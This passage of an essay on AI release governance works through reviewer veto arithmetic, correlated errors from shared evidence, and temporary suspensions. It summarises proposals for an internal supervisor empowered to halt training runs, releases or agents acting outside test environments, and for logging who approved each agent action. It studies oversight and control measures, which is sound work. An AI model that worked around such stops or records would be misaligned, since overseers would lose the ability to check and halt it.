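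The hardest choice is what to do if the parties still disagree at the deadline. Allowing the release by default protects the developer from a slow reviewer, while delaying it protects the public. The default could depend on how easily the developer can reverse the release. If a reviewer misses its deadline, the developer could release the model through an API but would have to wait to publish the weights.

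### The arithmetic of vetoes

Giving more people a veto catches more dangerous models, but it also holds up more safe ones. Suppose four reviewers check every model independently, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and misses half of the unsafe ones. If any one of them can block a release, all four approve a safe model about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so they block about 34% of safe models. An unsafe model gets through only if all four miss the problem, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

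Requiring more than one objection changes both figures:

| Objections needed to block a release | Safe releases blocked | Unsafe releases that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 6% |
| Two | 5% | 31% |
| Three | 0.4% | 69% |

Choosing between these rules is partly a value judgement, as the two board members from the earlier example show. She thinks a wrong release would be 99 times as bad as a wrong delay, and he thinks it would be nine times as bad. If 100 models each have a 3% chance of being unsafe, three will be unsafe on average. G is again the loss from withholding a safe model.

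If one objection is enough to block a release, the reviewers will block about 33 safe models and let through 0.19 unsafe ones on average. If two objections are needed, they will block about five safe models and let through 0.94 unsafe ones. The total losses by her values are about 52G with one objection and 98G with two, so she prefers the stricter rule. The losses by his values are about 35G and 14G, so he prefers the more lenient one. He would even prefer having no reviewers, with a loss of 27G, to letting any one of them block a release.

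But these totals assume that a blocked model is never released. Suppose instead that an objection delays the model by a month, and the developer uses the month to fix any real fault. If rivals will overtake the model in six months anyway, the delay loses a sixth of G. By his values, the total loss is then about 7G if one objection is enough to force a delay, and about 9G if two are needed. By hers, the figures are about 24G and 94G. Both would now let a single reviewer force a delay, although they still disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

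### What happens when reviewers share the same evidence

The 6% figure depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all rely on the developer's tests. Suppose 40% of unsafe models have a fault that those tests can't reveal. All four reviewers will miss every one of these. Suppose each of them also misses one in six of the other unsafe models, independently. Each reviewer still misses half of all unsafe models:

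0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

The chance that an unsafe model gets past all four is now

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.40.

So about 40% of unsafe models get through, more than six times as many as before, even though no reviewer has become worse. Adding a fifth reviewer would hardly help, because she would read the same test results. Giving one of the four her own access to the training records could help much more.

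Shared evidence also has a benefit, because reviewers who make the same mistakes object to the same safe models and so block fewer of them in total. If their errors on safe models overlapped completely, they would block 10% of those models instead of 34%. A panel of four that rarely disagrees may therefore look efficient while providing no more scrutiny than a single reviewer.

### The 3% model under a temporary suspension

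Now suppose the engineers estimate a 3% chance that a particular model is unsafe. The public limit is 1%, and the developer would accept 10%. Under a temporary suspension, the process might go like this:

1. The developer gives notice that it plans to release the model and hands over its test records.
2. The outside reviewer suspends the release for 30 days because 3% is above the public limit. She asks whether the misuse classifier catches dangerous requests that an attacker has split between several conversations.
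3. The classifier fails this test, so the developer improves it.
4. The evaluators test the new version and revise their estimate before the 30 days are over.

If the new estimate is 0.5%, the release goes ahead. By the first board member's values, the expected loss falls from 2.97G for an immediate release to about 0.66G for a release a month later, with 0.50G from the remaining risk and 0.17G from the delay (figures are rounded). By her colleague's values, it falls from 0.27G to 0.21G, so he gains slightly too. But he would support the suspension in advance only if he thought the repair had at least about a 73% chance of working.

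If the estimate is still 3% after a month, the developer can release the model even though that is three times the public limit. The suspension has then delayed a useful model without protecting anyone. A suspension therefore needs a second stage, in which an appeal panel can extend it if the model still exceeds the limit.

The panel could also allow a narrower release. At a 3% risk, release is acceptable if the possible loss is less than about 32 times G. By the first board member's values, the developer would have to cut the possible damage by about two-thirds without losing the benefits. Restricting the most dangerous abilities to vetted security companies might achieve this.

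### A supervisor who can stop things

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) combines a power to stop releases with two measures intended to make it work. It defines control as belonging to identifiable people, who must be able to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision and step in in time to change the outcome. By this definition, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have little control, because neither company has announced that the evaluators can stop anything.

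The first measure is a named owner for every important decision, including decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents to treat as minor. The second is a supervisor inside each company, who would have an employee's access but would not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could stop the company from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

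A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. The developer could appeal quickly, and anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish a signed explanation. These rules resemble a temporary suspension, but they also specify what happens when it expires.

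Developers would pay for supervision through a shared fund. The independent body could take no more than 20% of its money from any one contributor, so it would need at least five.

The third measure is to publish how long the company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every eight weeks and its only review team needs ten weeks for each. The fifth model would wait eight weeks before its review began, and the queue would keep growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". As a remedy, they propose a rule, published in advance, about which checks a company must finish before it takes the next step.

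Neither time measures safety, since the length of a review doesn't show how well it was done. A company could also shorten the apparent checking time by narrowing the review. The proposal would therefore have the supervisor record the times and the independent body define what counts as a finished review.

A company could start by publishing its decision owners, its two times and its rule. Publishing them would not oblige it to slow down, so it would lose little if its rivals did nothing. The supervisor would gain the power to stop things later, first through a contract that took effect only once enough developers had signed, and eventually through law. This order makes the first step easy, but the public would get the least protection while companies decided whether to take the second.

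The case for the proposal rests mostly on analogy. The paper lists fifty older arrangements, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations, without claiming that they would work for AI. In one discouraging example, the Swiss financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records.

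### Releasing a model and approving what it does

Some decisions can be made separately from the decision to release a model. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the company that builds a frontier model should keep strong authority over whether to release it, while the organisation using the model should have the final say over particular actions. A bank, for example, would decide whether an AI agent may transfer a customer's money.

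The builder knows what the model can do and can often see a serious danger first. But it knows little about the bank's contracts and customers or about local law, and it won't have to answer to the customer if the money goes missing. Wang calls this problem "authority without consequence". A single company that approved every important action by its models would also have a lot of power over other businesses.

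Wang compared official guidance from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and found more support for shared responsibility than for leaving the final say to the builder. The EU leans furthest towards the builder, which must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. But the organisation using the system also has duties, such as assigning people to oversee it and keeping logs.

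Wang's preferred system would attach a record to each important action, showing whether the organisation's rules allowed it, what the agent assumed, who approved it and what happened. Wang had proposed this system in an earlier paper, so the comparison is not a neutral test of it. Asking a person to approve every action would also remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so organisations would have to reserve approval for the most important actions.

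This division would make some releases easier to decide. If a bank could stop a bad transfer, reviewers would not need to predict every mistake a model could make there. But the argument depends on the user bearing the consequences. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears them, and the criminal can't be relied on to stop the attack. At release, reviewers therefore still have to deal with dangers to people other than the user, along with dangers from published weights.

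### When everyone shares the decision, who answers for it?

Sharing authority can make each person less careful. A reviewer who knows that three others will check the same model may reasonably expect them to catch what she misses. If all four think this way and each independently misses 84% of unsafe models instead of 50%, about 50% will get past all of them (0.84⁴), the same share that one careful reviewer would miss.

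Dividing the decision also makes it hard to find out afterwards who was at fault. The developer may truthfully say that the reviewers approved the release, the reviewers that they relied on the developer's data, and the officials that they only set the limit.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose decision records to prevent this. Before anyone acts on a decision, its owner would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. Someone would add the outcome later. The supervisor would see the full record, while the public would get a summary that left out dangerous details and the names of junior staff who objected. If a manager overrode a warning, the record would include the manager's name.

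Such records would have helped in several of the disputes at OpenAI. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that OpenAI ignored employees who warned by email that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. If OpenAI had kept such records, whoever dismissed the warning would have had to sign a written reason at the time. A record of the lawyers' advice could also have shown whether they had cleared the model that Murati testified about.

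Records can also make managers too cautious. A manager who expects public blame for any disaster may refuse every risky release, however large the benefits, much as a surgeon can lower his death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want investigators to judge how someone made a decision instead of how it turned out. A manager could then defend a release that went wrong by showing that she had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the objections in writing, but she could not defend ignoring a warning, even if nothing bad happened.

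A named owner of the decision can also become a scapegoat. If a company rushed its tests for months, blaming the executive who signed the final form would not address the real cause. The company should remain liable for the harm regardless of who signed, and investigators should be able to use the record to trace the earlier decisions.

The outsiders need to keep records as well. An authority that sets an outside limit should publish its reasons. The official who accepts a safety case should sign the acceptance, and both parties in a two-key system should sign the release. A reviewer who could have suspended a model but chose not to should have to explain why, since people rarely ask about an unused power until something has gone wrong.
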